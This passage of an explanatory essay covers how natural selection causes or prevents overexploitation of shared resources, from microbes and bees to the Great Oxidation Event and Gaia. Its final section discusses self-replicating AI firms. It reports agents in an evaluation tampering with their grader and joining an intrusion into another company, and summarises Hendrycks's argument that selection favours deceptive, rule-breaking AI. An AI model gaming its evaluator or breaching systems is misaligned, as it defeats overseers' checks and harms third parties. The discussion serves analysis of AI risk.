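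In both accounts, relatedness is the fraction of the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them. If every group has the same composition, relatedness is zero and group selection has no differences between groups to act on. Relatedness is 1 when each group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheaters, so cheaters have no cooperators to exploit.

Jones et al. (2023) say the apparent consensus is that kin selection and group selection are equivalent theories that differ mostly in their mathematics. West and Griffin go further and call group selection simply another way of doing the maths for kin selection. They say most evolutionary biologists avoid it because it can be more limited and often causes confusion. In particular, it can give the impression that selection maximises the success of groups. In their view, selection maximises inclusive fitness, which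 combines an individual's own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of relatives.

Sober and Wilson object that an account based only on individuals misses the cause. According to Khan's summary of their book, they hold that altruism cannot evolve without selection above the level of the individual, and that other explanations are strained. The two-group example partly supports their argument. Cooperators do no better than the cheaters in their own group, so they spread only because the groups differ. A supporter of kin selection can reply that relatedness already includes this difference, since the figure of 0.36 comes from comparing the groups in which cooperators and cheaters live.

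Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, take a position between these two. They show that models in which groups have fitness can be mathematically equivalent to models in which only individuals do. But they argue each kind can make some problems easier to understand, and recommend switching between them.

Which description is more useful depends partly on the organism. The wells in the T4 experiment have clear boundaries, so it makes sense to compare them as groups. On a continuous lawn of bacteria, each cell has a slightly different set of neighbours, so any division into groups would be arbitrary, but relatedness between neighbours is still well defined. The group description also fits well when groups produce offspring groups, as when spores from one *Myxococcus* fruiting body go on to build another.

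The simple form of Hamilton's rule is also harder to apply to microbes. Much of the standard theory assumes that a trait has small effects that add up, as in the two-group example, where each extra cooperator adds the same benefit. But cheating in microbes can have large effects, and a public good may do little until enough cells produce it. The benefit, b, then changes as cheaters become more common, so a value measured when they were rare may give the wrong answer after they have spread.

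The remaining disagreement is mostly about causes and which method is more useful, and it rarely affects predictions about whether a shared resource will last. Both sides hold that costly restraint spreads only if restrained individuals interact with each other more often than they would by chance, and both reject the older idea that restraint evolves just because it benefits the species.

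## What else stops overexploitation?

Unrelated individuals can also avoid ruining a shared resource if taking more of it no longer benefits them. Neighbours may destroy the extra gain, each user may suffer the damage it causes, or the gain may shrink as an individual takes more or as the population becomes less dense. All of these mechanisms fail under some conditions, and several work much better when group members are at least slightly related.

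### Policing

Workers in many insect colonies can lay eggs, but a worker that does so uses time and food on her own sons instead of on the colony. Rankin and colleagues report that other workers regularly eat these eggs. A worker gains nothing from laying eggs that are eaten, so she does better to help raise the queen's brood.

Honey bee workers have a genetic reason to eat each other's eggs. A worker's relatedness is 0.25 to the queen's sons, 0.375 to a full sister's sons and 0.125 to a half-sister's sons. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages only 0.15. She therefore passes on more of her genes by eating other workers' eggs and sparing the queen's. She would not have this reason if all the workers were full sisters.

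Both bee tragedies in the first section arise where policing fails. *Melipona* queens and workers grow up in the same kind of sealed cell, so adults cannot control which a larva becomes, and parasitic Cape honey bee workers lay eggs that escape policing.

In 1995 Frank added policing to his model of competition within groups. Dionisio and Gordo restate it in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation* (2007). Each individual puts an effort a, between 0 and 1, into policing, and the group's average effort is A. Policing removes a fraction A of every contest, and with it the same fraction of the gain and of the damage. An individual with competitiveness x, in a group that averages y, then has success

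w = [A + (1 − A)x/y] (1 − ca) [1 − (1 − A)y],

where c is the fraction of its success that an individual gives up by policing at full effort.

Without policing, competitiveness settles at 1 − r and output at r, the relatedness within the group. Suppose a mutant then polices with a small effort d. Its relatives do the same, so the group's average effort is rd and output rises by rd(1 − r). The mutant pays cd times its success, or cdr. The gain is larger if

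r < 1 − c.

Policing spreads when it reduces the enforcers' fitness only slightly and relatedness is not too high. Close relatives already limit their own exploitation, so policing has little damage left to prevent.

This condition shows when policing can begin, but not how far it will go. Suppose c is 0.1. Under the formula, policing effort in groups of four equal, unrelated lineages rises to its maximum, and average success rises from 25% to 90%. With a hundred lineages, average success rises only from 1% to about 10%. Policing effort stops at about 10% because beyond that point an individual does better by leaving the policing to others.

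Policing is itself a public good, so members can free-ride on it. Punishing those who fail to punish doesn't solve the problem, because that also burdens whoever does it. Rankin and colleagues conclude that punishment is easier to explain when it barely reduces the punisher's fitness, as with egg-eating, or when punishers receive more cooperation in return.

A powerful partner can also enforce cooperation for its own benefit. The squid *Euprymna scolopes* keeps glowing bacteria in a light organ and needs the light they produce. As Foster recounts in *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (2004), the squid prevents bacteria that lack the light-producing enzyme from growing there.

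Even reliable punishment can fail if it is too mild. Kareva, Morin and Karev (2018), in *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers*, modelled consumers that grow faster the more they take. A consumer that takes more than 1 reduces the resource. One penalty they tried levels off as consumption grows. With settings from their plots, a mutant that takes 2 among residents that take 1 gains 1 in growth rate but loses 1.33 to the penalty, so it doesn't spread. A mutant that takes 5 gains 4 and loses only 2.67, so it spreads.

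Another penalty rises with the cube of the excess. It stops the mutant that takes 5, but it is so small for slight excesses that consumption still climbs to about 1.75. Kareva and colleagues also found that rewarding light consumers was not enough without punishing heavy ones. Their model leaves out what punishers lose by punishing, so it cannot show whether any individual would punish.

### Private access

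Herders who share a pasture could agree to limit their animals, or they could divide some of the land among themselves. An owner who overgrazes his own plot bears the damage. Dionisio and Gordo describe dividing the land as making the resource more excludable, and they regard damage that spreads to everyone as the fundamental cause of the tragedy.

One of their formulas shows how much it helps to confine the damage. If each individual bears a fraction g of its own damage and shares the rest with the group, its success is

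(x/y)[1 − gx − (1 − g)y].

In a very large group of unrelated individuals, competitiveness settles at 1/(1 + g). Output is zero when g is 0, a third of the maximum when g is 0.5, and half when g is 1. Half is lost even when g is 1 because individuals can still win shares from their neighbours. Private access therefore has to protect what an owner saves as well as confine the damage the owner does. In Dionisio and Gordo's full model, it does both, and costly exclusion then spreads under the same condition as policing, r < 1 − c.

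Legumes create such boundaries for the bacteria that fix nitrogen in their roots. The bacteria live in separate nodules, and a plant can give more food to the nodules that supply more nitrogen. Rankin and colleagues cite an experiment in which the plants detected how much nitrogen their bacteria fixed and punished those that fixed less. This should work less well if cheaters and cooperators share a nodule, because the plant would then punish both.

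Territories work similarly. An animal that leaves food uneaten in its own territory can return for it later, if the food stays there and rivals stay out. But defending the boundary takes time and energy, and fighting over territories can itself become a tragedy of the commons. Yeast producers also have private access to the small share of sugar they keep for themselves (see the section on microbes), which takes less energy than defending a territory.

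### Diminishing returns

An individual has less reason to compete hard if each extra unit of effort brings it less than the one before. Foster tested how much this protects a group by changing the first part of Frank's formula. Instead of gaining in proportion to the effort x that it puts into competing, an individual gains

1 − (1 − x)^k,

where a larger k means that returns diminish faster. The table gives the resulting output for groups of unrelated individuals. The first row uses x² instead, so that returns accelerate.

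| Benefit from half the maximum effort, as a share of the full benefit | Output with 5 members | Output with 100 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% (accelerating) | 11% | 0.5% |
| 50% (proportional, k = 1) | 20% | 1% |
| 75% (k = 2) | 33% | 7% |
| 88% (k = 3) | 43% | 15% |
| 97% (k = 5) | 54% | 29% |

Diminishing returns help groups of both sizes, but large groups still lose most of their output. As the number of unrelated members grows without limit, output falls toward zero for any fixed value of k, because even a tiny private gain outweighs a member's share of the damage.

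In Foster's model, making competition more harmful to the group does not reduce the group's total loss if the harm stays proportional to effort. In his example of two meerkat species, one suffers twice as much from each contest over reproduction but evolves to compete half as often, so the total loss is the same in both.

The benefits of cooperation can also level off as effort increases. In a group of five, this can raise competitive effort slightly, from 80% to 83%, while raising output from 20% to 43%. Members withdraw effort from the shared task when more of it would achieve little.

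Foster's best-documented case is blood-sharing in vampire bats. About 18% of the bats in a roost fail to feed on a given night, and others regurgitate blood for them. Giving blood away brings a full bat only a little closer to starvation, because it cannot use all its blood efficiently, but the same blood gives a hungry bat much more time. Foster took the shape of this diminishing-returns curve from Gerald Wilkinson's measurements and predicted nearly ideal sharing once relatedness exceeded about 0.05. Average relatedness within a roost is 0.08 to 0.1.

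The measurements make diminishing returns a plausible explanation, but they do not show that diminishing returns alone maintain blood sharing. Foster used time until starvation as a proxy for reproductive success, and bats may also favour relatives or repay earlier help. The protection against overexploitation would weaken if bats evolved a way to store surplus blood and use it to produce offspring.

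### Conflict that eases as numbers fall

Competition can also bring less benefit as it thins the population, as in the contest between neighbours in the section on theory. Rankin and colleagues discuss this feedback as a way to prevent a component tragedy from becoming a collapsing one, and Daniel Rankin modelled it in a separate 2007 paper. Some bacteria, for example, make less toxin against rivals when their population is sparse. Fighting over breeding sites may become pointless when many sites are empty.

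This brake prevents extinction only if it stops escalation before density falls too low for the population to survive. In that contest, escalation stopped at a density of 0.25. If the population also needed a density of at least 0.5 to find enough mates, it would die out before escalation stopped, because selection at 0.5 still favours more competition.

Cheaters can lose their advantage too late to stop overexploitation. In the stirred flask of *Pseudomonas*, measurements showed that they lost most of it only when the culture was already too sparse to recover.

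A falling population may not reduce the advantage of selfishness if the gain does not come from neighbours. For example, the chromosome that gave Lyttle's male flies only sons kept its advantage however few flies remained. A competing species can also eliminate a population before its internal conflict eases, as in the model of species-level selection described earlier.

### Costs built into cheating

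Some cheaters fail because the mutation that lets them cheat also damages something they need. One example, from the section on wild populations, is the loss of the *dimA* gene in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. In this species, about a fifth of the cells in a group die to form the stalk.

Cells of the same amoeba that lack another gene, *csA*, are less likely than normal cells to end up in the stalk. But Dionisio and Gordo report that normal cells recognise one another and preferentially let other normal cells become spores, which prevents the mutants from benefiting from their cheating.

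These defences work without kinship, policing or planning, but they last only as long as the same gene controls both the cheating and its disadvantage. A mutation that let cells avoid the stalk without the disadvantage would spread. Large populations are more likely to produce such a mutation because more cells divide.

Bacteria can also limit cheating by using quorum sensing to make a public good only when they are numerous. In the model by Moffett and colleagues mentioned in the section on microbes, this switch held back cheaters better than constant production did, but it could also make the population die out sooner, depending on how much making the good burdened the cells and on what else they could eat.

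Moffett and colleagues tried 625 combinations of settings for cells with no other food, starting with one cheater among established producers. Making the enzyme reduced growth by 10% of the most the enzyme could provide. In every combination, the switch shortened the population's average survival time. When numbers fall, the switch stops cells from making the enzyme they need, and chance deaths can then wipe them out. When other food supplied a fifth as much growth as the enzyme could, and making the enzyme reduced growth by 15% of that maximum, the switch lengthened survival in the main version of the model, although other settings could reverse this.

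The signal can also help cheaters. In the model, cheaters that produced the signal but not the enzyme took over more often than cheaters that produced neither, and the population died out sooner.

Combining safeguards may not help either. If producers benefit privately from their enzyme, a switch that delays production also delays that benefit. When the private benefit was large enough, the switch made cheaters more likely to take over in some starting mixtures. Moffett and colleagues did not base their numbers on measurements, so their results show that this could happen, but not how often it does.

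### When restraint comes and goes

Even if a depleted resource favours cooperation, the population may not settle into a steady balance. In 2016 Joshua Weitz and colleagues published a model in which cheaters do better when the resource is plentiful and cooperators when it is scarce. Cheaters run the resource down, cooperators then become common and restore it, and cheaters return once it has recovered. Weitz and colleagues called this cycle an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

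A simple version of such a model uses x for the share of cooperators and n for the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full):

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(2x − 1).

Cooperators become more common when the resource is below 0.5, and the resource recovers when cooperators are in the majority. If cooperators start as half the population and the resource starts at 0.7, the resource cycles between 0.7 and 0.3 indefinitely. If it starts at 0.9, it falls as low as 0.1 before recovering. A resource that could not regrow from below 0.2 would survive the smaller cycle but would be destroyed at the first low point of the larger one.

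In other versions the swings widen, so a resource may survive several cycles and then collapse. Weitz and colleagues found that a population averts the tragedy only if an individual in a depleted environment does better by cooperating, even when surrounded by cheaters. If cooperation becomes worthwhile only after many others cooperate, the resource may never recover.

Foster describes a different cycle in groups that individuals can leave. Cheaters displace cooperators, individuals that live alone displace the cheaters, and cooperators then displace the loners. The option to leave keeps cheaters from taking over permanently, but only if an individual can survive without the group.

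People can respond to a threat before it reaches them. In *Averting Evolutionary Suicide from the Tragedy of the Commons*, Lansing, Chung and colleagues (2021) propose that threats to a valuable shared resource strengthen a community's ability to govern itself. They surveyed 496 farmers in 20 Balinese *subaks*, associations that share irrigation water and coordinate planting to control pests. Subaks that reported serious threats, such as water shortages, generally had few breakdowns in collective decisions. Kulub Atas had the highest threat score, 90, and a breakdown score of 4, while Betuas scored 24 for threat and 71 for breakdowns.

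The evidence for this proposal is limited. The least threatened subak, with a score of 9, also had almost no breakdowns, so cooperation does not seem to require a threat. Betuas was in trouble largely because of a new highway and land speculation. A survey taken at a single time cannot show whether threats cause cooperation. The farmers were choosing how to behave, so a subak's collapse would not be evolutionary suicide in the biological sense.

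Feedback from the environment can also reward cooperation directly. Lansing (2017) modelled how farmers' planting decisions affect water shortages and pests, which then affect later decisions. In the model, coordination spread from small areas to whole landscapes, and total harvests approached their maximum. The predicted planting patterns matched images of real terraces.

### What each safeguard needs

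| Mechanism | What it requires | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policing | Selfish acts that others can detect and undo cheaply | Disguised cheating, mild penalties, or members who leave policing to others |
| Private access | Boundaries that confine damage and protect the owner's savings | Costly defence, resources that move, or cheaters inside the boundary |
| Diminishing returns | Extra competition that brings less and less, in small or related groups | Accelerating returns, or very large groups of unrelated members |
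| Density feedback | A selfish gain that shrinks as neighbours become scarce | A survival threshold that the population crosses before the gain disappears |
| Genetic costs of cheating | One gene that controls both cheating and something the cheater needs | A mutation that separates the two effects |
| Production only at high density | A reliable signal, and usually another source of food | False signals, or a sparse population that cannot live without the good |
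| Cooperation that returns when the resource is scarce | A benefit from cooperating even among cheaters, and a resource that can recover | Swings that take the resource below the level from which it can regrow |

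## What happens when the harm falls on other species?

Natural selection restrains a species from harming others only if the individuals doing the harm, or their relatives, suffer more of the consequences than their competitors do. A lineage can therefore flourish while making its surroundings unfit for much of the life around it. Cyanobacteria may have done this when they added oxygen to the air, though there is little direct evidence of a mass die-off. It is unclear what could protect a whole planet from such damage, because planets do not compete with one another. Combinations of species that destabilise their environment tend not to last, but they disappear only after doing the damage, and all other life may die out with them.

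### Waste that harms someone else

A constructed example shows the difference between ruining one's own resource and ruining another species'. Suppose that cells of species A grow faster if they have a higher metabolic rate, x, but also release more waste. At density N, a mutant with rate x' grows at

1 + x' − N − sxN,

where xN is the amount of waste in the water and s is how badly it harms species A. The waste mixes and reaches every cell equally, so the mutant's advantage over the residents is x' − x whatever the value of s. Selection raises the metabolic rate whether or not the waste harms A.

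Species B lives in the same water. It would settle at a density of 1 on its own, and the waste lowers that by 0.5xN.

| Metabolic rate of A | Density of A if the waste harms it (s = 2) | Density of A if the waste is harmless to it (s = 0) | Density of B when the waste is harmless to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |

If the waste harms A, A suffers a component tragedy. If the waste is harmless to A, A doubles its numbers while B dies out. B's extinction is not evolutionary suicide, because only A has evolved.

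Kinship can limit the damage only if the waste harms A. Suppose each pond contains a single clone of A. If the waste harms A, ponds whose clones have a low metabolic rate hold more cells and send out more colonists, so restraint spreads. If the waste is harmless to A, ponds whose clones have a high metabolic rate send out more colonists, and selection between ponds speeds up the destruction of B.

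When species A harms species B, B's decline affects A's evolution only if A needs something from B and the A cells that harm B most also lose the most of what it provides. A bacterium that damages the root it lives in may meet both conditions, but one that changes the atmosphere does not, because the gas spreads around the world.

### How oxygen entered the air

Photosynthesis requires a source of electrons. Early photosynthetic microbes took them from substances in limited supply, such as hydrogen and dissolved iron. The ancestors of cyanobacteria evolved a way to take them from water, which, as *Adaptation to life on land at high O2* explains, released oxygen as waste. According to *Bioavailable phosphite in the surface ocean during the Great Oxidation Event*, life's output of organic matter might have increased tenfold as this kind of photosynthesis spread.

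To release less oxygen, a cell would have had to split less water and so grow more slowly. Any benefit from lower oxygen levels would have gone to the whole planet, including the cell's competitors. Oxygen may have harmed its producers too. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* reports that cyanobacteria from old lineages grow faster under a simulated early atmosphere without oxygen, though such an atmosphere may also differ from today's in other ways.

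The same paper dates the group that includes living cyanobacteria to about 3.2–2.8 billion years ago, but notes that other estimates exist. Oxygen built up much later, because the early Earth was rich in substances that reacted with it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* cites evidence that oxygen appeared for brief periods as early as 2.9 billion years ago.

Geologists date the lasting rise in oxygen, the Great Oxidation Event, mainly from sulphur in old rocks. When the air contains almost no oxygen, sunlight acting on sulphur gases produces an unusual mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses). This signature disappears once oxygen exceeds about a millionth of its present level. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* lists other signs, including the appearance of red beds on land and the disappearance from river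 sands of uranium minerals that break down in oxygen.

Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode*, date the episode to between about 2.43 and 2.06 billion years ago. But Siciliano, Ostrander and colleagues (2025), in *When did the Great Oxidation Event begin?*, warn that its timing, especially its start, remains considerably uncertain. Oxygen also did not rise steadily. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* describes a peak between 1% and 40% of the present level, followed by an inferred collapse before 2.06 billion years ago.

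Geologists also disagree about when the air became permanently oxygenated. A study in Nature, reported by the earth-science magazine Eos, moved the date from about 2.32 billion years ago to about 2.22 billion, after 200 million years of fluctuation. The later date rests on sulphur signatures of oxygen-free air that reappear in younger South African rocks. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* that these signatures might record real drops in oxygen, or might come from older rocks that eroded and washed into the sea.

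The dispute was still open in 2026. *Onset Of Persistent Surface Ocean Oxygenation During The Great Oxidation Event* (Cowing, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that favours a date of 2.32 billion years ago, while Alcott and colleagues accept the later date.

### Did oxygen cause a catastrophe?

According to *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, evidence of mass extinction among the microbes living when oxygen built up in the atmosphere remains scant, although mass mortality is a reasonable inference. Popular accounts often say that oxygen killed most of the life then on Earth. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, for example, presents the resulting extinction as one of the worst biological disasters in the planet's history. The usual argument is that oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it, and life had evolved without it.

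Some indirect evidence comes from a modern site that resembles the early Earth. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* found extremely diverse microbes where there was no oxygen and markedly fewer kinds in water exposed to it. The study suggests that oxygen similarly curtailed many ancient lineages. But comparing two living communities cannot show how many lineages disappeared over two billion years ago, or how quickly.

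There are also reasons to doubt a sudden worldwide die-off. Oxygen may have appeared briefly, long before its lasting rise, which would have given some microbes time to evolve defences. Alcott and colleagues report that the deeper ocean stayed mostly free of oxygen during the event, so microbes that could not tolerate it still had a huge refuge. Their descendants live today in mud, animal guts and other places that oxygen does not reach. Oxygen probably drove many microbes out of surface waters, but nobody has shown that it caused a mass extinction.

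The evidence for a fall in productivity is also mixed. Luo, Junium and colleagues (2018) argue in *Nitrogen fixation sustained productivity* that microbes that take nitrogen from the air kept productivity up after oxygen rose. A 2019 study by Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues used sulphate minerals to infer a large collapse in productivity, but placed it around the end of the Great Oxidation Event, hundreds of millions of years after oxygen first rose. A collapse that late would be poor evidence that oxygen poisoned the ocean's producers at the start.

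Severe glaciation is better documented, but its cause is uncertain. Harada and colleagues count at least three global-scale glaciations during this period, and possibly four. In some of them, ice extended close to the equator. Oxygen could have triggered the cold by reacting with methane, a greenhouse gas that had helped warm the planet. The sulphur signature of oxygen-free air disappears in rocks older than the first glacial deposits, which is consistent with this explanation.

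Ice may also have caused oxygen to rise. In Harada and colleagues' model, carbon dioxide builds up until the ice melts, and the hot climate that follows washes nutrients from the land into the sea. Photosynthesis increases, and oxygen rises over the next one to ten million years. The later glaciations could therefore be as much a cause of oxygenation as a result of it, and Harada and colleagues say the mechanisms linking the two remain unclear.

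If cyanobacteria did freeze the planet, they harmed themselves along with everything else. Selection among cyanobacteria could not have prevented this, because the cold would have come long after the cells that caused it had died, and it would have harmed the descendants of heavy and light oxygen producers equally.

### Can selection protect a whole planet?

In the 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps to keep Earth habitable. One puzzle it bears on is why Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years although the Sun has grown steadily brighter.

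Lovelock and Andrew Watson showed how such regulation could work in a model called Daisyworld. Black daisies spread when the planet is cold, and they warm it by absorbing sunlight. White daisies spread when it is hot, and they cool it by reflecting sunlight. Together they keep the temperature within a range that suits them both. But the model assumes that whatever helps a daisy also helps the planet, and oxygen shows that this need not be true.

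The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced Gaia, a self-regulating planet. Bodies have defences against selfish cells because bodies without them left fewer descendants, but Earth has no descendants and does not compete with other Earths. *Gaia as Solaris* (2022) describes Dawkins's argument that Gaia would require a "Universe full of dead planets". Without selection among planets, nothing seems to stop a species from benefiting from a good climate while contributing nothing to it, or from ruining it.

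In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez reply that Earth could count as an organism even if it never evolved by natural selection. That may justify calling the planet an organism, but it doesn't explain what would protect its climate.

Group selection can protect some environments within a planet. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, by Lenton, Daines and colleagues, describes a model of connected flasks in which microbial communities that improve their local conditions grow denser and spread into neighbouring flasks. This works only if each community experiences the conditions it creates. The atmosphere mixes worldwide and can take a long time to respond, so selection between communities can't protect global temperature or oxygen levels in this way.

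### Selection without offspring

Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia and argued that survival alone can act as a kind of selection. Suppose a thousand planets have life. On half of them, life destabilises the climate and has a 10% chance of dying out every 100 million years, while on the other half the chance is 1%. After three billion years, about 21 of the unstable planets and 370 of the stable ones still have life. Stable planets make up 95% of the survivors, even though no planet reproduced or became any safer.

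In this example, life has died out on 609 planets, much as Dawkins said the hypothesis would require. Astronomers cannot yet tell how many real planets have lost life this way.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call the basic principle almost a tautology, because it amounts to saying that things which survive have properties that let them survive. It explains why observers find themselves on a stable planet but gives no reason to expect one in advance. The idea is more informative if planets also change, because a biosphere that has lasted longer has had more time to acquire stabilising features, such as a wide range of microbes that can keep nutrients circulating after a disaster.

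A single planet can also go through repeated trials, which Lenton and colleagues call sequential selection. A new form of life destabilises the environment, some species die out, and the survivors form a different arrangement. If that one is unstable too, the process repeats. If each new arrangement is equally likely to last one million or 100 million years, the planet will spend 99% of its time in the long-lasting ones, provided that no collapse kills all life.

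The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated the principle in the late 1940s with a machine he built from four bomb-navigation devices. It rewired itself at random whenever certain quantities left their permitted range, and stopped when it found a stable setting.

Sequential selection is much weaker than natural selection. It can find a workable arrangement but cannot refine it over generations, as selection among organisms can. An arrangement also fails only by damaging the planet, so there is no warning beforehand.

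Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, argue that a planet can do better than this if it keeps a store of diversity, because life can then rebuild after a collapse from dormant microbes, species in refuges and genes that pass between unrelated microbes. In an earlier version of their model, fast-growing species tend to fill the gap after each collapse, so the total population rises. Newcomers then have less room to establish themselves, and collapses become rarer. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) calls this "Entropic Gaia", the claim that stable periods between catastrophes grow longer.

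Earth's record is weak evidence for these ideas, because people could have evolved only on a planet where life had survived. That would be true whether regulation is common or Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

### The Medea hypothesis

The American palaeontologist Peter Ward took the opposite view in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009), which he named after the woman in Greek myth who killed her children. He argued that life tends to undermine the conditions it needs, and that it has caused many of the worst disasters in its history. His examples include the rise of oxygen, the glaciations that accompanied it, and later mass extinctions that he attributed to microbes releasing poisonous hydrogen sulphide from oxygen-poor oceans.

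These cases make it hard to believe that life reliably protects itself, but they do not show that life usually does harm. The evidence that oxygen caused mass death is thin, and a list of disasters leaves out the times when life prevented one. Oxygen also made possible the animals and other organisms that now depend on it, so whether its rise was harmful depends partly on which species one considers.

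Some models used to defend Gaia also produce the kind of disaster that Ward describes. In one version of the flask model, "rebel" microbes grow quickly on a resource that the others barely use, and change the environment so much that the rest of the community crashes. The community usually recovers, but occasionally everything dies. Cyanobacteria resemble these rebels because they used water, an abundant resource that other photosynthetic microbes could not use.

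Other planets could eventually help to settle the question. Lenton and colleagues suggest that if life tends to stabilise its planet, the inhabited planets that astronomers find should be older on average than if life has no effect, and younger if it tends to destroy itself. But it is hard to work out what ages to expect if life has no effect.

### A planet that sets its own temperature

Worden (2009), in *Notes from the Greenhouse World*, modeled a simple planet to test whether evolution would undermine climate regulation. In the simplest version, one species consumes a gas that does not warm the planet and releases a greenhouse gas, which gradually turns back into the first. The temperature would settle between 0, if the atmosphere had no greenhouse gas, and 100, if it had only greenhouse gas. The species grows fastest at its preferred temperature and survives only within 10 degrees of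 it. This preference is the only trait that can mutate.

The species begins with a preference of 20 on a planet at nearly 30, where it barely survives. A mutant that prefers slightly more warmth grows better and takes over. Because it grows better, it also releases more greenhouse gas, which warms the planet further. This looks like the start of a runaway, but solving Worden's equations, with the total amount of material set to 1, shows why it stops:

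| Preferred temperature | Actual temperature | Gap | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 29.5 | 9.5 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 39.0 | 9.0 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 46.5 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| 48 | 48 | 0 | 0.48 |

The planet warms by less than the population's preferred temperature rises, so the gap between the two closes. The population grows by almost two-thirds as this happens, which is the opposite of a tragedy of the commons. Each mutant spreads because it is better suited to the current climate, and its spread never moves the climate further from the temperature it prefers.

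The result offers limited reassurance because the model leaves out the most obvious kind of cheater, a mutant that grows faster by releasing a different mix of gases, as the ancestors of cyanobacteria did. The species in the model can also adapt to any temperature on the planet, while real organisms have physiological limits. The model shows that a tragedy is not inevitable when organisms control their climate, but it does not test whether regulation would survive free-riding.

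Worden then added species that consume and release different gases. Random communities usually lost some species before reaching a stable arrangement. Once evolution had stopped, Worden introduced another species and let the process start again.

Some newcomers harmed other species without harming themselves. One newcomer consumed a gas whose breakdown products fed two other species. One dwindled and the other died out, while the planet's temperature hardly changed. In another case, which Worden calls "evolutionary murder", the extinction came later. The newcomer adapted to the climate and used its food more efficiently, until too little food reached a species further along the chain. Because the newcomer suffered no loss in either case, Worden argues that these extinctions are better described as conflict than as a tragedy of the commons.

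A true tragedy occurred when a newcomer disturbed the temperature. In one run, the newcomer displaced two species, and the planet cooled slightly. The cooling hurt the three remaining species, which released less of the gas that kept them warm. The planet cooled faster, and eventually everything died, including the newcomer. Worden notes that this collapse depended on a small imprecision in the simulation, but that others did not.

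Total extinction usually came after about 10 to 30 changes in the community. Worden takes this as evidence that destructive newcomers are rare, because if half of all changes were fatal, only about one community in a thousand would survive ten of them. But even if each change had only a 5% chance of killing everything, fewer than 1% of planets would survive a hundred changes. Worden suspects that a community could become safe from invasion once it had a consumer for every gas, but the simulations were too complex to provide enough data to test this.

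## Would self-replicating AI firms evolve by natural selection?

Self-replicating AI firms would evolve by natural selection if they differed from one another, passed on how they operate to the firms they founded, and founded new firms at different rates. These conditions are easy to meet. Wolves meet them, and so do farm dogs, even though people often choose which dogs breed. Whether selection would favour firms that harm people depends more on who decides which firms multiply, and on whether those people can tell useful firms from those that mainly copy themselves.

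### The hypothetical firm

A self-replicating AI firm is a hypothetical company run by AI systems that can found and fund more companies like itself. It sells something, pays for its electricity and computing power, and uses part of the surplus to set up another company with the same software and instructions. People may own shares in it or buy its products, but nobody has to approve the new company.

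Present systems fall short mainly in that last respect. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao write that humans still have considerable influence over which AI systems get deployed, funded and replicated. They also mention the size that groups of AI agents had reached. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. In an OpenAI evaluation the same year, about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into another company, Hugging Face. Neither case involved a company that supported itself on its own earnings or founded another.

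### What would count as an individual?

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires DNA, so companies and software could meet them. But it isn't obvious whether to treat the company or the software as the individual.

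| Candidate | What it passes on | What counts as an offspring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | Its software, instructions and business methods | A company that it founds and funds |
| Model | Its weights, the numbers set by training | A copy, or a successor trained from it |
| System prompt (a model's standing instructions) | Its wording | A rewritten version given to another agent |
| Policy (a way of behaving) | A tendency shared by a family of models | More computing power that runs the same policy |

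The choice of individual affects what counts as success. A firm that grows from ten data centres to a thousand without founding another company has no offspring if the firm is the individual, but many if each running copy of its model is. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* treats growth without distinct births, such as the growth of empires, as a marginal case of natural selection.

Lo and Zhao avoid the problem by counting units of computing power. They define an individual as one unit, the fixed amount needed to run one copy of a standard model, and its offspring as the units it carries into the next cycle of training and deployment. A cycle lasts from a few months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 cycles.

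Founding a company is a self-replicating firm's closest equivalent to reproduction, but natural selection also requires the new firm to resemble its founder. Suppose one type of firm founds twice as many companies as its rivals, but every new company installs whichever software is best at the time. The type that founded more companies then gains no share of the next generation, however profitable it was.

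### The case for selfish AI

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early and influential case that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, he argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there will be many of them, they will differ, and people will keep and copy some more than others. He also argued that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between partners who return favours, and Hendrycks doubted that these would hold between humans and much more capable AI systems.

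In Hendrycks's argument, companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI systems outcompete those that hold back, and they adopt whichever systems work best, including deceptive ones with weak moral constraints. This can happen without any person or machine intending it. If a system that ignores some burdensome rule spreads 5% faster per cycle than one that obeys it, the ratio of rule-breaking to rule-following systems doubles in about 14 cycles. Hendrycks expected such changes to come quickly because AI systems can go through generations far faster than animals.

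The calculation assumes that breaking the rule does not make anyone stop using the system.

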